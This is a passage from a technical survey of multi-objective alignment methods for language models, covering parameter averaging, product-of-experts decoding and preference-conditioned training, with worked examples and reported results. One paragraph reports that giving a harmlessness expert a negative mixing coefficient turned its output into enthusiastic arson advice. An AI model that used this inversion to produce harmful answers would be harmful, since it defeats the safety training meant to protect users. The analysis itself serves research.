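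Rewarded Soups reports a different kind of failure in its experiment on locating objects in images. It trained separate experts for small, medium and large objects, and the expert for small objects got worse at large ones. Averaging the parameters of all three gave a model about as accurate as the one they were trained from. Training on a weighted sum of the three rewards did no better, so the problem may lie with the task or the training rather than with the averaging.

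For opposed rewards, Rame and colleagues propose first training one model on the sum of all the rewards, then training each expert from that model instead of the original one. The experts would start from a reasonable compromise and would need to change less. They did not test this on the image task, but adding a model trained on an equal mixture improved their captioning front.

### A network where no average is optimal

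*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the second working hypothesis behind rewarded soups can fail. For the usual KL penalty and almost all alternatives in a large family, there are rewards, a network and preference weights for which no average of the experts' parameters gives the best policy. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the proof, which uses three responses and a small two-layer network. In the version in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), each reward is 1 for one response and 0 for the others, and the reference model gives all three equal probability.

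In a simplified example of how this can happen, the network gives response i a probability proportional to exp(aᵢbᵢ), where a and b stand for parameters in two successive layers. At β = 1, the best policy for reward 1 has exponents (1, 0, 0), which expert 1 can produce with a = b = (1, 0, 0). Expert 2 can likewise produce the best exponents for reward 2, (0, 1, 0), with a = b = (0, 1, 0).

For preference weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), the best policy has exponents (0.5, 0.5, 0). The equal soup of experts 1 and 2 has a = b = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and multiplying the two layers gives only (0.25, 0.25, 0), because averaging halves each expert's contribution in both layers. No other coefficients give the best policy either. The first two exponents would each have to exceed the third by 0.5, which requires λ₁ and λ₂ to be at least 0.71 each, but their sum cannot exceed 1.

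In this example the loss is small. The soup gives each of the first two responses with probability 0.360 instead of 0.384, and its penalized score is 0.353 instead of 0.359. The general theorem does not give the size of the loss. It shows that suitable networks and parameters exist, but not that fine-tuning from a shared starting point would lead to them.

Shi and colleagues discuss the shared start separately for the case where fine-tuning changes only a model's last layers. If the last layer is linear, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the experts' scores for each possible next token, which is approximately the optimal way to combine them, as the next section explains. If the last layer is self-attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, two of its matrices affect the output only through their product. Flipping the sign of both leaves the model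 unchanged, but averaging the flipped matrices with the originals gives zero, as with the separately averaged LoRA factors in the previous section. Fine-tuning makes small changes and is unlikely to flip the sign of a whole matrix, so this problem concerns models from different sources more than rewarded soups.

They also point out that even where some average is optimal, the relation between the preference weights and the right coefficients can be complicated, so setting λ = w can give poor results. The quadratic example with reward scales is a simple case. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) compared several methods on quality, safety and honesty at seven settings of the preference weights and found a related problem. Five of the seven rewarded-soups models were on the front, more than for the paper's own method, but the models were clustered. Their spacing score was 0.0865, against 0.0024 for the paper's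 method, and a lower score means more even spacing. A user who moves the preference weights in equal steps would see almost no change at some steps and a large change at others.

Shi and colleagues found that mixing the experts' outputs gave a better front than rewarded soups for every pair among helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They also tried negative coefficients, which should push a model away from a reward. At coefficients of 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, the soup kept repeating the word "Start", while the output mixture still produced sentences. Rame and colleagues found that coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1 could be used to deliberately lower a captioning reward, so soups may still work with coefficients slightly outside that range.

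### Bone Soups

The quadratic theory also suggests a way to improve soups. As the preference weights change, the best model moves along a curve from one expert to the other, and the soups lie on the straight line between its ends. If the developer instead trains the two experts at points on the curve further in from its ends, the line between them stays closer to the curve. Xie and colleagues do this by training every expert on a mixture of all the rewards, with one reward dominant.

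With two rewards, the first expert might train with preference weights (0.6, 0.4) and the second with (0.4, 0.6). I call the larger weight, s, the skew. With n rewards, each expert puts weight s on its main reward and divides the remaining weight equally among the others. A skew of 1 gives an ordinary rewarded soup.

The developer can no longer use the preference weights as mixing coefficients, because equal shares of these experts would already correspond to (0.5, 0.5) and the full first expert only to (0.6, 0.4). Xie and colleagues choose the coefficients so that the experts' training mixtures, combined in those proportions, add up to the user's preference weights. If the columns of a matrix B hold the training mixtures, then w = Bλ and

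λ = B⁻¹w.

For two rewards, this means λ₁ = (w₁ − 1 + s) / (2s − 1). At a skew of 0.6, preference weights of (0.5, 0.5) give coefficients of (0.5, 0.5). Weights of (0.6, 0.4) give (1, 0), and weights of (0.8, 0.2) give (2, −1), which is outside the line segment between the two experts.

#### A worked example

Xie and colleagues illustrate the idea with two parameters, x and y, and the rewards

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

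The single-reward experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their equal soup is at (2, 0). The best model at equal preference weights is at (2, −0.6). The equal mixture of two experts with skew 0.6 is at about (2, −0.58).

This comparison understates how well rewarded soups can do because it fixes λ at 0.5. The table adds a soup whose λ the developer chose by search, and it covers other preference weights. Each number is the shortfall from the best attainable weighted sum.

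| Preference weight on r₁ | Soup, λ = w | Soup, best λ | Skew 0.8 | Skew 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.498 | 0.874 |
| 0.8 | 0.576 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.257 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.271 | 0.062 | 0 | 0.029 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.219 |

At equal preference weights, searching for λ removes about 70 percent of the soup's shortfall, and skewed experts remove most of the rest. The skewed experts perform badly at the ends, where the developer has to extrapolate beyond them along a straight line while the curve bends away. The smaller skew is better in the middle and worse at the ends. A developer with enough compute for four training runs could add the two single-reward experts and use them at the ends.

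#### Results on language models

Xie and colleagues tested the method with LLaMA-2 7B on assistant replies and Reddit summaries, and with the smaller T5-large on long-form question answering. They measured hypervolume, where higher is better, across eleven settings of the preference weights.

| Pair of rewards | Rewarded soup | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful, humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
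| Faithful summary, preferred summary | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factual, relevant answer | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Complete, relevant answer | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual, complete answer | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The gains range from 5 percent to more than 80 percent. In the question-answering tests, Bone Soup's fronts came close to MORLHF's and surpassed them in two of the three pairs. Bone Soup also still outperformed rewarded soups when Xie and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds.

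The method was weak at the ends of the front in the worked example but strong there in the question-answering tests. Models extrapolated from skewed experts scored higher on single rewards than experts trained on those rewards alone. The quadratic theory does not predict this result, which more likely comes from training. Xie and colleagues found that training was more stable with mixed rewards, and suggest that several reward models correct one another's errors. Part of the method's advantage therefore comes from better experts and would not appear if training on a single reward worked perfectly.

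Another part may come from an extra step that Xie and colleagues take after mixing. They move the parameters further from the instruction-following model they started from, by 10 to 50 percent of the distance already covered, and choose the amount on validation data. This improved the front in their test on helpfulness and harmlessness. Rewarded soup does not include this step, and moving further from the starting model normally increases the KL divergence too. Some of the extra reward may therefore come from greater divergence from the reference model, which a fair comparison would have to control for.

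#### How much the skew matters

Choosing the skew takes some additional training. Xie and colleagues trained experts at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual number of steps and kept the value with the largest hypervolume. On question answering, these short runs picked 0.6 for all three pairs. After full training, the results for the three values were close together:

| Skew | Factual, relevant | Complete, relevant | Factual, complete |
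|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.17 |

By these figures, the short runs chose the best value for only one of the three pairs, but every value beat the rewarded soup. Xie and colleagues also tried eight irregular mixtures that did not follow their rule, and all eight beat the rewarded soup. One of them had the same average rank as the regular mixture with skew 0.7. Training on some mixture seems to matter more than the choice of mixture.

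The mixing coefficients λ matter more than the skew of the experts. When Xie and colleagues kept the skewed experts but set λ = w, the merged model did worse than a rewarded soup on the factuality and completeness pair and only slightly better on the other two pairs. With a skew of 0.6, setting λ = w limits the merged models to trade-offs between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), whatever the preference.

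The skew cannot be too close to equal shares either, because the experts would be nearly identical and the coefficients very large. At a skew of 0.6, a user who cares only about the first reward gets a model whose parameters are three times the first expert's minus twice the second's. If each expert's parameters carry independent random error from training, this combination has about 3.6 times the error of a single expert, compared with 1.4 times at a skew of 0.8. Similar extrapolation with large negative coefficients broke the soup in Shi and colleagues' experiment, although skewed experts lie closer together, so the same coefficients move the parameters less.

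Xie and colleagues used reward models and GPT-4 as judges, ran no human evaluation, and tried at most three rewards at once. Lee and colleagues raise a more basic objection to both kinds of soup: no training run optimizes the mixed models that users receive. A developer can check a mixed model on validation prompts, but can improve it only by changing the experts or the coefficients.

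## Can the experts' outputs be mixed instead of their parameters?

Mixing the experts' output probabilities avoids the losses that averaging their parameters can cause, and the exact rule for mixing them follows from the KL penalty.

### The product rule

Suppose expert i has reached the best policy for reward rᵢ, starting from the reference model π₀ with penalty strength β. By the exponential formula,

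πᵢ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(rᵢ(x, y) / β) / Zᵢ(x).

Now raise each expert's probability to the power wᵢ and multiply the results. The preference weights sum to 1, so the reference probabilities combine to π₀(y|x) again, and the exponents add up to the weighted sum of rewards:

π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · πₙ(y|x)^wₙ = π₀(y|x) · exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / β) / constant.

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so rescaling the left-hand side to sum to 1 over all responses gives exactly MORLHF's target policy. Researchers call such a combination a *product of experts*. The mixing coefficients equal the preference weights, so the developer doesn't need to search for λ or have access to the reward models.

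In the three-response example, with β = 0.1, expert 1 answers A 99.75 percent of the time, C 0.25 percent and B 0.005 percent. Expert 2 does the same with A and B swapped. At equal preference weights, the product for A is √(0.9975 × 0.000045), or 0.0067. The product for B is the same, and the product for C is 0.0025. Dividing each product by the total of all three gives the probabilities of the optimum in the earlier section.

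| | Product of experts | Average of the experts' probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, B, C | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 0.499, 0.499, 0.002 |
| Expected score on each reward | 0.484 | 0.4998 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Penalized score | 0.476 | 0.461 |

Averaging the probabilities is the same as picking an expert at random for each response, so it does worse on the penalized score, as the coin flip between A and B did. A response that is likely under only one expert stays fairly likely in the average, while the product favors responses that have reasonable probability under every expert.

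The rule needs the same reference model and the same β for every expert. If expert 2 had been trained with half the β, its reward would count double in the product, and a user who asked for reward weights of (0.5, 0.5) would get the best policy for (1/3, 2/3).

It also needs experts whose small probabilities are accurate. The product for B is right only if expert 1 gives B a probability of 0.005 percent rather than, say, 0.05 percent, and reinforcement learning rarely samples such an unlikely response. The KL penalty makes an expert's probabilities reflect how its reward ranks all the responses. Without the penalty, this information is lost. Shi and colleagues give an example with two rewards and four responses, where each expert always gives its own favorite. One of the other two responses is a good compromise and the other is not, but the experts are the same whichever one is the compromise.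 Shi and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the experts, including parameter averaging, can recover the best policy in such cases.

### Why mixing token by token is only approximate

Sampling exactly from the product would require summing it over all possible responses, which is as infeasible as computing Z(x). The practical substitute applies the rule one token at a time. It raises each expert's next-token probabilities to that expert's power, multiplies them across experts, and rescales the results to sum to 1 over the vocabulary. It then chooses a token and repeats.

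The rescaling introduces an error. Let Sₜ be the sum that the decoder divides by at step t. It equals 1 if the experts agree exactly on the next token, and it approaches 0 if they favor entirely different tokens. The two distributions are related by

(product over whole responses) ∝ (token-by-token result) · S₁ · S₂ · … · S_T.

The exact product thus penalizes responses along which the experts disagree, and the token-by-token decoder drops that penalty.

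Suppose A and B begin with the same token and C begins with a different one. Both experts choose the shared first token 99.75 percent of the time, so the decoder does too. The experts split only at the second token, where S₂ = 0.013, but by then the decoder can no longer switch to C. The decoder gives A and B 49.9 percent each and C 0.25 percent, the same as picking an expert at random. If the three responses had different first tokens, the decoder would match the product exactly.

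In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) measured this gap on a small language model trained to optimize features of style such as readability. They sampled 96-token responses from the token-by-token decoder and reweighted them by the Sₜ factors. The KL divergence between the decoder and the exact product ranged from 0.62 to 2.72 and grew with the number of rewards. But reweighting hardly changed the average reward, and in all six comparisons the decoder was closer than the exact product to the policy that reinforcement learning produced. Readability builds up evenly over a text, so the experts may seldom disagree late and sharply, as A and B do. A choice between refusing and complying could be a harder case.

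### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues turned the product rule into an algorithm, *multi-objective decoding*. For the usual KL penalty, it works as follows.

1. Run every expert on the prompt and the text so far.
2. For each possible next token, add up the experts' log-probabilities, each multiplied by its preference weight.
3. Append the token with the highest total, and repeat until the response ends.

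This is greedy search. The general version is a beam search, which keeps the K best partial responses at each step instead of one and scores each by its product so far, without rescaling. Keeping more than one can change the result. Suppose that in the earlier example, where C scored (0.7, 0.7), A and B again share a first token. Each expert rarely answers C, so greedy search takes the shared opening and ends at A or B, with a weighted sum of 0.5, even though the exact product puts most of its probability on C. A beam of two keeps C's opening for one more step, after which C has by far the highest product. Shi and colleagues used a single beam in their experiments.

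Their main guarantee is that the response with the highest product has the highest probability under the reference model among all responses whose weighted reward is at least as high. Any more probable response with at least that much reward would have had a higher product. The guarantee is limited because the developer does not choose the reward threshold, and because it assumes that the search finds the best complete response, which greedy search may not do.

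A second theorem allows for imperfect experts. If each expert's log-probability for every response is within L of the ideal policy's, and both the experts and the ideal policies are within C of the reference model in KL divergence, the penalized score is at most 2βe^C · L below the best possible. The exponential makes this bound very loose. In the three-response example, C is about 4.2, so the bound for L = 0.1 is 1.4, while the best possible score is 0.476.

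### The experiments of 2024

Shi and colleagues trained experts from 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models with PPO. On Reddit summaries, output mixing generally produced a better front than both rewarded soups and MORLHF, using eleven settings of the preference weights. On assistant replies, it beat rewarded soups for every pair of rewards but fell behind MORLHF when trading harmlessness against humor. With experts trained by DPO on BeaverTails, it did slightly worse than MODPO.

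The headline result comes from mixing three experts, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. At equal preference weights, the output mixture had an average reward of 0.44, which is 12.8 percent higher than the soup's 0.39. This is less impressive given that picking one of the three experts at random would average 0.41, and the humor expert alone would score 0.66 because it did fairly well on all three rewards. Output mixing beat the soup in seven of ten mixed settings. The soup won in the other three, all of which gave helpfulness a preference weight of at least 0.4.

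These scores also omit the KL divergence from the reference model, which the product rule's objective penalizes. Shi and colleagues could not measure it because greedy search produces one response per prompt rather than a distribution. They offered sample responses as evidence that the mixtures had not drifted far. A mixture that scores below the humor expert may still be the better policy once the penalty is included, but we can't determine this from the experiment.

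Another test combined models of different sizes, which parameter averaging cannot do. A 7-billion-parameter coding model received a coefficient of 0.75, and two 13-billion-parameter models, trained for safety and for general quality, shared the remaining 0.25. The mixture solved 45.1 percent of coding problems, against 41.7 for the coding model alone, and the rate of toxic output fell from 5 to 0.58. On grade-school math it scored 44, above the coding model's 33 but below the general-quality model's 49.5. Equal coefficients gave 48.5 on math but only 22.0 on coding, which was lower than any of the three models scored on coding alone. The product rule does not strictly cover this case, since models of different sizes cannot share a reference model.

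Output mixing still worked with the negative coefficients that made the parameter soup fail, but its answers became harmful. When Shi and colleagues changed the coefficients for helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the mixture answered a question about arson with enthusiastic advice. Anyone who can set the coefficients freely can therefore use a harmlessness expert to produce harmful behavior without any training. A company that let users set the coefficients would have to enforce limits on them.

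### Mixing policies during training

In multi-objective decoding, the experts are trained separately and their outputs are mixed only when the model responds to a user. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) introduce PRISM, a method that does the mixing during training. They argue that summing rewards before each update makes conflicting objectives compete for the same parameter change.

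PRISM has one expert per reward and one *negative* expert, which learns to produce responses that fail on at least one reward. The experts share one language model, and each has its own short prefix of trained input vectors. To choose a token, PRISM multiplies each reward expert's logits (the raw scores that a network converts into next-token probabilities) by a coefficient, adds up the results, and subtracts γ times the negative expert's logits. The coefficients sum to 1 + γ. This is the product rule with a failure score added as an extra reward that has a negative preference weight.

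Every training response comes from the mixture, and a version of GRPO uses the response's scores to update each expert. The reward experts' updates change their prefixes and the shared model, but the negative expert's updates change only its prefix, so that the shared model does not learn to fail.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GRPO on a sum or product of the rewards, and with GDPO, which rescales each reward separately before adding them. In the science experiments, models were rewarded for correct answers and for following a required format. The overall score averages format, accuracy and the share of answers that meet both requirements. On the smallest model, PRISM scored 62.7 and the best alternative scored 45.0. Most of this gap came from formatting. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 81 percent of PRISM's answers had the right format, against 28 percent for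 the best alternative, while accuracy was 33.0 against 30.8 percent. On a second model, the published lead is 8.0 points, but one of PRISM's averages does not match the scores it summarizes, and correcting it reduces the lead to about 2.6. On a third model, the lead was 0.6.

The gains elsewhere were small too. In tool use, PRISM's formatting was correct more often than GDPO's (95.2 against 93.8 percent), and its accuracy on one of two measures was practically the same (36.2 against 36.4). For helpfulness and harmlessness, it averaged 3.41 against 3.26 on the Alpaca test prompts, and 5.61 against 5.57 on prompts from a safety dataset. Removing the negative expert lowered one measure of tool-use accuracy from 36.2 to 34.8, and letting each expert generate its own training responses lowered it to 34.6.

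Liang and colleagues say that a single PRISM run yields a whole family of policies. Their derivation supports this only for one update from a fixed reference policy. In practice, the current mixture becomes the reference for the next update, so the coefficients used in training influence every expert. The final policies therefore have no simple relation to the MORLHF optimum. The evidence on trade-offs is also limited. They tried three settings on tool use, each with a coefficient of 0.55 for one reward and 0.25 for the other two, and the favored quality was highest each time. They did not map a Pareto front or compare PRISM with soups or multi-objective decoding.

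### Predicting the result of a training run

If the product rule worked perfectly, mixing existing experts would give the same policy as a new training run on the combined reward. To test this, Hamidieh and colleagues trained experts on single rewards, mostly from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and then trained *target policies* on combinations of the same rewards. They checked how close their method, PoEM, came to each target by mixing the experts token by token.

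The coefficients were set in two ways. The first used the true proportions in the combined reward. The second estimated the coefficients without knowing those proportions. Several responses to each of a few hundred prompts were scored with the new reward, and log(πᵢ/π₀) was calculated for every expert and response. Each prompt's average was subtracted from both the scores and the log ratios, which removes the constants Zᵢ(x), and the coefficients were then fitted by regression. They need not sum to 1. If they don't, the reference model enters the product with the remaining share.

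In the table below, reward error is the gap between PoEM's gain in reward and the target's, as a fraction of the target's gain. The ranges cover the two ways of setting the coefficients. Relative KL is PoEM's divergence from the target policy divided by the reference model's, so a value below 1 means PoEM is closer to the target than the reference model is.

| Experts | Combined rewards | Median reward error | Median relative KL | PoEM closer than the reference model |
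|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text features, trained with GRPO | 32 | 0.19–0.28 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| The same features, trained with DPO | 32 | 0.19–0.21 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| 4 models of general quality, trained with PPO | 8 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, trained with PPO | 3 | 0.07–0.22 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

Training twice on the same reward also gives different policies, so Hamidieh and colleagues repeated some runs. On nine of the GRPO combinations, PoEM and the second run had the same median reward error, though the second run was closer to the target on six of them. On math problems with rewards for correctness and length, PoEM came within 1.3 percentage points of the target's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length, while the best single expert missed by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

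Mixing failed most clearly with the DPO experts. Their mixtures earned about the right reward but were usually further from the target policy than the untrained reference model was. Hamidieh and colleagues suspect the cause is DPO's reliance on a fixed set of responses.

The results for the text features also depend on a correction. GRPO and DPO discard the scale of the reward, so a policy trained on a mixture of rewards moves about as far from the reference model as an expert does. But the experts' changes partly cancel when PoEM averages them, so the mixture stays too close to the reference model. If k equally weighted experts make unrelated changes, the average change is only 1/√k as large as a single expert's. To correct for this, Hamidieh and colleagues multiplied the combined change by a factor they estimated from the experts. PPO with a KL penalty keeps the reward's scale, so experts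 trained that way needed no correction.

PoEM can also be applied to a reward that is not a combination of the experts' rewards. Before using a mixture, Hamidieh and colleagues calculate its *coverage*, the share of the new reward's variation that the fitted mixture explains on prompts left out of the fit. They left out each of 50 experts in turn and predicted it from the others. Of the 23 predictions with higher coverage, 3 recovered less than half of the reward gain and ended further from the target than the reference model. Of the other 27, 15 did both. Coverage can be misleading when a reward has a rare exploit, because the sampled responses may not include it.

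### Parameter mixing and output mixing compared

| | Rewarded soup | Output mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory while answering | One model | Every expert, or one base model and an adapter per expert |
| Computation per token | One pass through the network | One pass per expert |
| What the experts must share | Architecture and starting point | Vocabulary |
| Changing the trade-off | Compute new averaged parameters | Change the coefficients |
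| Match with the MORLHF optimum | Exact only in special cases | Exact for whole responses from ideal experts, approximate token by token |

Three separate 7-billion-parameter models at 16-bit precision take up about 42 gigabytes, compared with 14 for a soup. Adapters remove most of the extra memory but not the extra computation. Liang and colleagues run all their experts as one batch, which keeps the time per token close to that of a single pass on hardware with spare capacity, but the total computation still grows with the number of experts.

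Output mixing also avoids the batching problem of merged models, because the experts stay the same for every user and only the coefficients differ.

Two proposals would reduce the computation required. Shi and colleagues give a formula for steering a large model with small experts, so that only the small models run several times, but they did not test it with several objectives. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest *distilling* a mixture, which means training one model to imitate it. The distilled model would run as fast as a soup, but its trade-off would be fixed, so a developer would need an additional training run for each policy chosen from the front.

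## How can one model serve every trade-off?

A *preference-conditioned policy* is a single model that takes preference weights as part of its input. The developer trains it with many different weights and afterwards changes the trade-off by changing the input. This avoids the objection that, with soups and output mixing, no training run optimizes the mixed model a user receives.

Lee and colleagues trace the idea of conditioning one model on preference weights to a 2011 reinforcement learning method that fed the weights into the function it learned. Some researchers in that field still train a population of separate policies because they argue that conditioning scales poorly as the numbers of situations and objectives grow. Conditioning starts out easier with language models, because a model that follows instructions already changes its answers somewhat when the prompt states a preference.

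### Training on an average of preferences

Write J_w(θ) for the weighted sum of expected rewards that a network with parameters θ earns when its input includes the preference weights w. The standard objective is to maximize

E[ J_w(θ) ], with w drawn from a distribution p,

usually minus a KL penalty. In practice, the developer draws new preference weights for every prompt and lets the model respond to the prompt and the preference weights together. The reward is the weighted sum at those preference weights, and an ordinary reinforcement learning update follows.

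There is a simple argument that this produces the whole front. Let V(w) be the highest weighted sum the network could reach at w if it were trained for w alone, and call V(w) − J_w(θ) the shortfall. If some setting of the parameters has no shortfall at any w, then every setting that maximizes the average has an average shortfall of zero. Because the shortfall is never negative, it must then be zero at every w, except possibly at weights that p has zero probability of drawing. If p gives some probability to every region of preference weights, and the shortfall changes continuously with w, there are no exceptions. The single model then does as well at each w as a separate training run would, and any such p gives the same result.

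The KL penalty makes the network's task easier because the network doesn't have to learn the exact value of w at which the best policy would otherwise jump.

### When one network cannot match every optimum

The argument assumes that one setting of the parameters is best for every user at once. This assumption can fail in the earlier example, where responses A, B and C score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). Without a KL penalty, the best response is B while the first preference weight is below 0.3, then C up to 0.7, and then A. A network that can switch responses only once as the weight increases can't give the best response for every user.

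If training draws the preference weights evenly, the network does best by giving B when the weight on the first reward is below 0.5 and A when it is above, for an average score of 0.750. Giving C up to a weight of 0.7 and A above that averages 0.745. With the first option, a user with equal preference weights gets 0.5, although C would have given them 0.7. If the draws cluster around equal weights instead, the second option scores higher, but a user who cares only about the second reward gets 0.7 instead of 1. When capacity is short, the training distribution p therefore determines which users get poor results.

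Lee and colleagues prove in general that a policy change can raise the average weighted sum while making some users worse off. If the change raises the weighted sum by some amount in one region of preference weights and lowers it by the same amount in another, the average rises whenever the second region has less than half the probability. For example, if 80 percent of draws improve from 0.8 to 0.9 and 20 percent fall from 0.6 to 0.5, the average rises from 0.76 to 0.82, even though the users who were already worst served do worse.

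They also show that the first argument holds approximately when the model is only near-optimal. If one conditioned model comes within ε of the best weighted sum at every w, then it is Pareto-optimal to within ε at strictly positive preference weights. As evidence that ε is small, they point out that their model's fronts are similar to MORLHF's. But MORLHF's policies can fall short of the best attainable ones, so this comparison can only give a lower bound on ε.

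### Target scores in the prompt

The earliest of these methods for language models did not use reinforcement learning. In 2023, SteerLM trained a model on responses labeled with their levels of various attributes, so that a user could ask for particular levels. *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to several reward models.

1. Score every response in a dataset with each reward model.
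2. Write the scores into the prompt.
3. Fine-tune one model to produce the response given the prompt and its scores.

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that in RiC, the developer then converts a user's preference weights into target scores and puts those in the prompt. A user who wants the safest possible answer gets a prompt with a high harmlessness target. In one of the paper's examples, a request for bomb-making instructions carries the scores "harmless: 5, helpful: -3", and the matching response is a refusal.

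In a later stage of RiC, the model generates new responses and trains on the ones that score well. When Lee and colleagues reran the method, in each round they generated 20,000 responses, applied a threshold at the 70th percentile of each reward, and continued fine-tuning for 4,000 steps. Yang and colleagues report that RiC needed about 10 percent as many GPU hours as their multi-objective reinforcement learning baseline.

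RiC's conversion from preference weights to target scores is a weak point. With n rewards, RiC sets the target to the maximum score for any reward whose preference weight exceeds 1/n, and lowers it only for the others. With two rewards, a user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and one who gives it 0.9 both get the maximum helpfulness target, and only their harmlessness targets differ. The developer also needs to know each reward's range.

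Another problem is that the training data contain few examples of the score combinations users often request in the prompt. Gu and colleagues plotted the scores of responses in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Most responses had middling scores on both, and few scored high on both. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the data, whereas reinforcement learning can find responses better than any in the dataset. RiC's later stage makes up for only part of this difference.

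### ParetoHqD: small datasets and separate models

Gu and colleagues responded to these problems by discarding most of the data. Their method, ParetoHqD, is often compared with RiC, but like MODPO it fine-tunes a separate model for every setting of the preference weights. Each run is much shorter than MODPO's.

The developer first finds the responses whose scores no other response in the dataset dominates. If there are too few, the developer sets them aside, finds the undominated responses among the rest, and repeats until there are enough. For each choice of preference weights, the developer then draws a ray in the space of reward scores and trains on the 100 responses closest to it. The ray starts at the point with the maximum of every reward and passes through the point

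rᵢᵐⁱⁿ + wᵢ (rᵢᵐᵃˣ − rᵢᵐⁱⁿ) on each reward i.

For two rewards that run from 0 to 1, preference weights of (0.3, 0.7) give a ray from (1, 1) through (0.3, 0.7). Along it, the first reward's shortfall from the maximum is always 7/3 of the second's. The two shortfalls are equal once each is multiplied by its preference weight, so for two rewards the ray is the line where the two terms of the Chebyshev objective are equal. This is why the method can pick out data from a dent in the front. Gu and colleagues confirmed this on a subset of HH-RLHF that they had constructed to have a dent. None of the 100 responses with the highest weighted sum came from the dent.

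Training on so few examples can lead to overfitting, so ParetoHqD adds a second stage. With two rewards, three of the fine-tuned models each answer 10,000 new prompts. The developer again selects the answers near the front and trains each model on the 50 that best match its preference weights. On helpfulness and harmlessness, ParetoHqD had a larger hypervolume than RiC (0.753 against 0.633) and used 42 percent as many GPU hours.

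Most of the compute goes into generating the new answers, which happens once. Each extra trade-off adds less than one GPU hour. A developer could therefore train a model when a customer asks for it, but would have to store and maintain every model, which Gu and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Preference weights in the prompt

In 2025, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues introduced MO-ODPO, a method that puts the preference weights in the prompt, in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Lee and colleagues, who reimplemented the method, describe its training loop. The developer draws weights from a fixed distribution and adds them to the prompt as text, and the model generates responses. In each sampled pair, the response with the higher weighted sum of rewards becomes the preferred one, and the developer trains the model on these pairs with the DPO loss. After training,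 the developer writes the user's weights in the same place in the prompt.

The loss uses only the order of the two responses, so a response that scores 0.01 higher than the other gets the same label as one that scores 1 higher. Because the label is certain, unlike a split vote among annotators, the loss keeps pushing the two responses' probabilities apart in both cases. The resulting policy may not match MORLHF's target.

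Lee and colleagues also point out that if the rewards have different scales, the one that varies most determines the labels, so the method first rescales each reward to roughly the range from 0 to 1. They add that if the starting model's responses to a prompt hardly differ on the two rewards, changing the preference weights never changes a label, so the labels don't train the model to respond to the weights. They saw something like this with LLaMA-2 7B and LoRA adapters, where the front stayed bunched together even after four passes over the data. The original experiments trained a larger model for longer, without adapters, and produced a spread-out front. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to their setting.

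He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, use PPO instead and add a second goal. Their method, multi-objective control, puts a marker and a number for each reward at the start of the prompt. Besides the weighted sum, training maximizes

−max(D − φ, 0),

where D is the mean squared difference between the model's average rewards and the preference weights, and φ is a tolerance. At preference weights of (0.8, 0.2), the model should get rewards close to 0.8 and 0.2. This keeps different preference weights from producing the same behavior.

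The two goals can conflict, so each update combines their gradients in the proportions that make the combined gradient shortest. Unless that gradient is zero, a small step along it improves both goals. Computing separate gradients for a large model would take a lot of computation, so He and colleagues derive an upper bound on the combined gradient's length that depends on quantities PPO already calculates. They say their method takes about as much computation as ordinary RLHF with one reward, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single workstation GPU.

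The second goal treats a reward above its preference weight as an error. Suppose a policy scores (0.9, 0.9) at preference weights of (0.5, 0.5), so D is 0.16. If the tolerance φ is smaller than that, the second goal pushes both rewards down while the weighted sum pushes them up. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so some combination of them is zero and training stops, even though both rewards could still improve. He and colleagues accept part of this by design, arguing that a higher reward is not always better for controllability. A developer who wants the best attainable scores would have to choose the tolerance and the reward scales carefully.

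In experiments by He and colleagues, the method improved the fronts. With humor and helpfulness as the rewards, its hypervolume was 14.2, against 6.7 for RiC, and with harmlessness and helpfulness it was 10.2 against 9.3. They trained on only eleven settings of the preference weights, in steps of 0.1, and then tried four random settings in between. The model showed no obvious loss of quality, and its rewards still followed the preference weights. They also tried a simulated task in which a fisherman divides his time between fishing and gathering wood. Separate PPO runs on weighted sums tended to favor one activity heavily, as one would expect where a front is nearly flat, while the single conditioned model spread out along the front.

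### Preference weights in the parameters

A developer can also let the preference weights change the network directly. *Panacea* (2024) does this with a variant of LoRA that writes each layer's correction as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row, multiplied by a number called a singular value. Most of the singular values are learned and shared by all users. The last n are the preference weights, multiplied by a learned scale s. Leaving out a constant factor, a layer's parameters are

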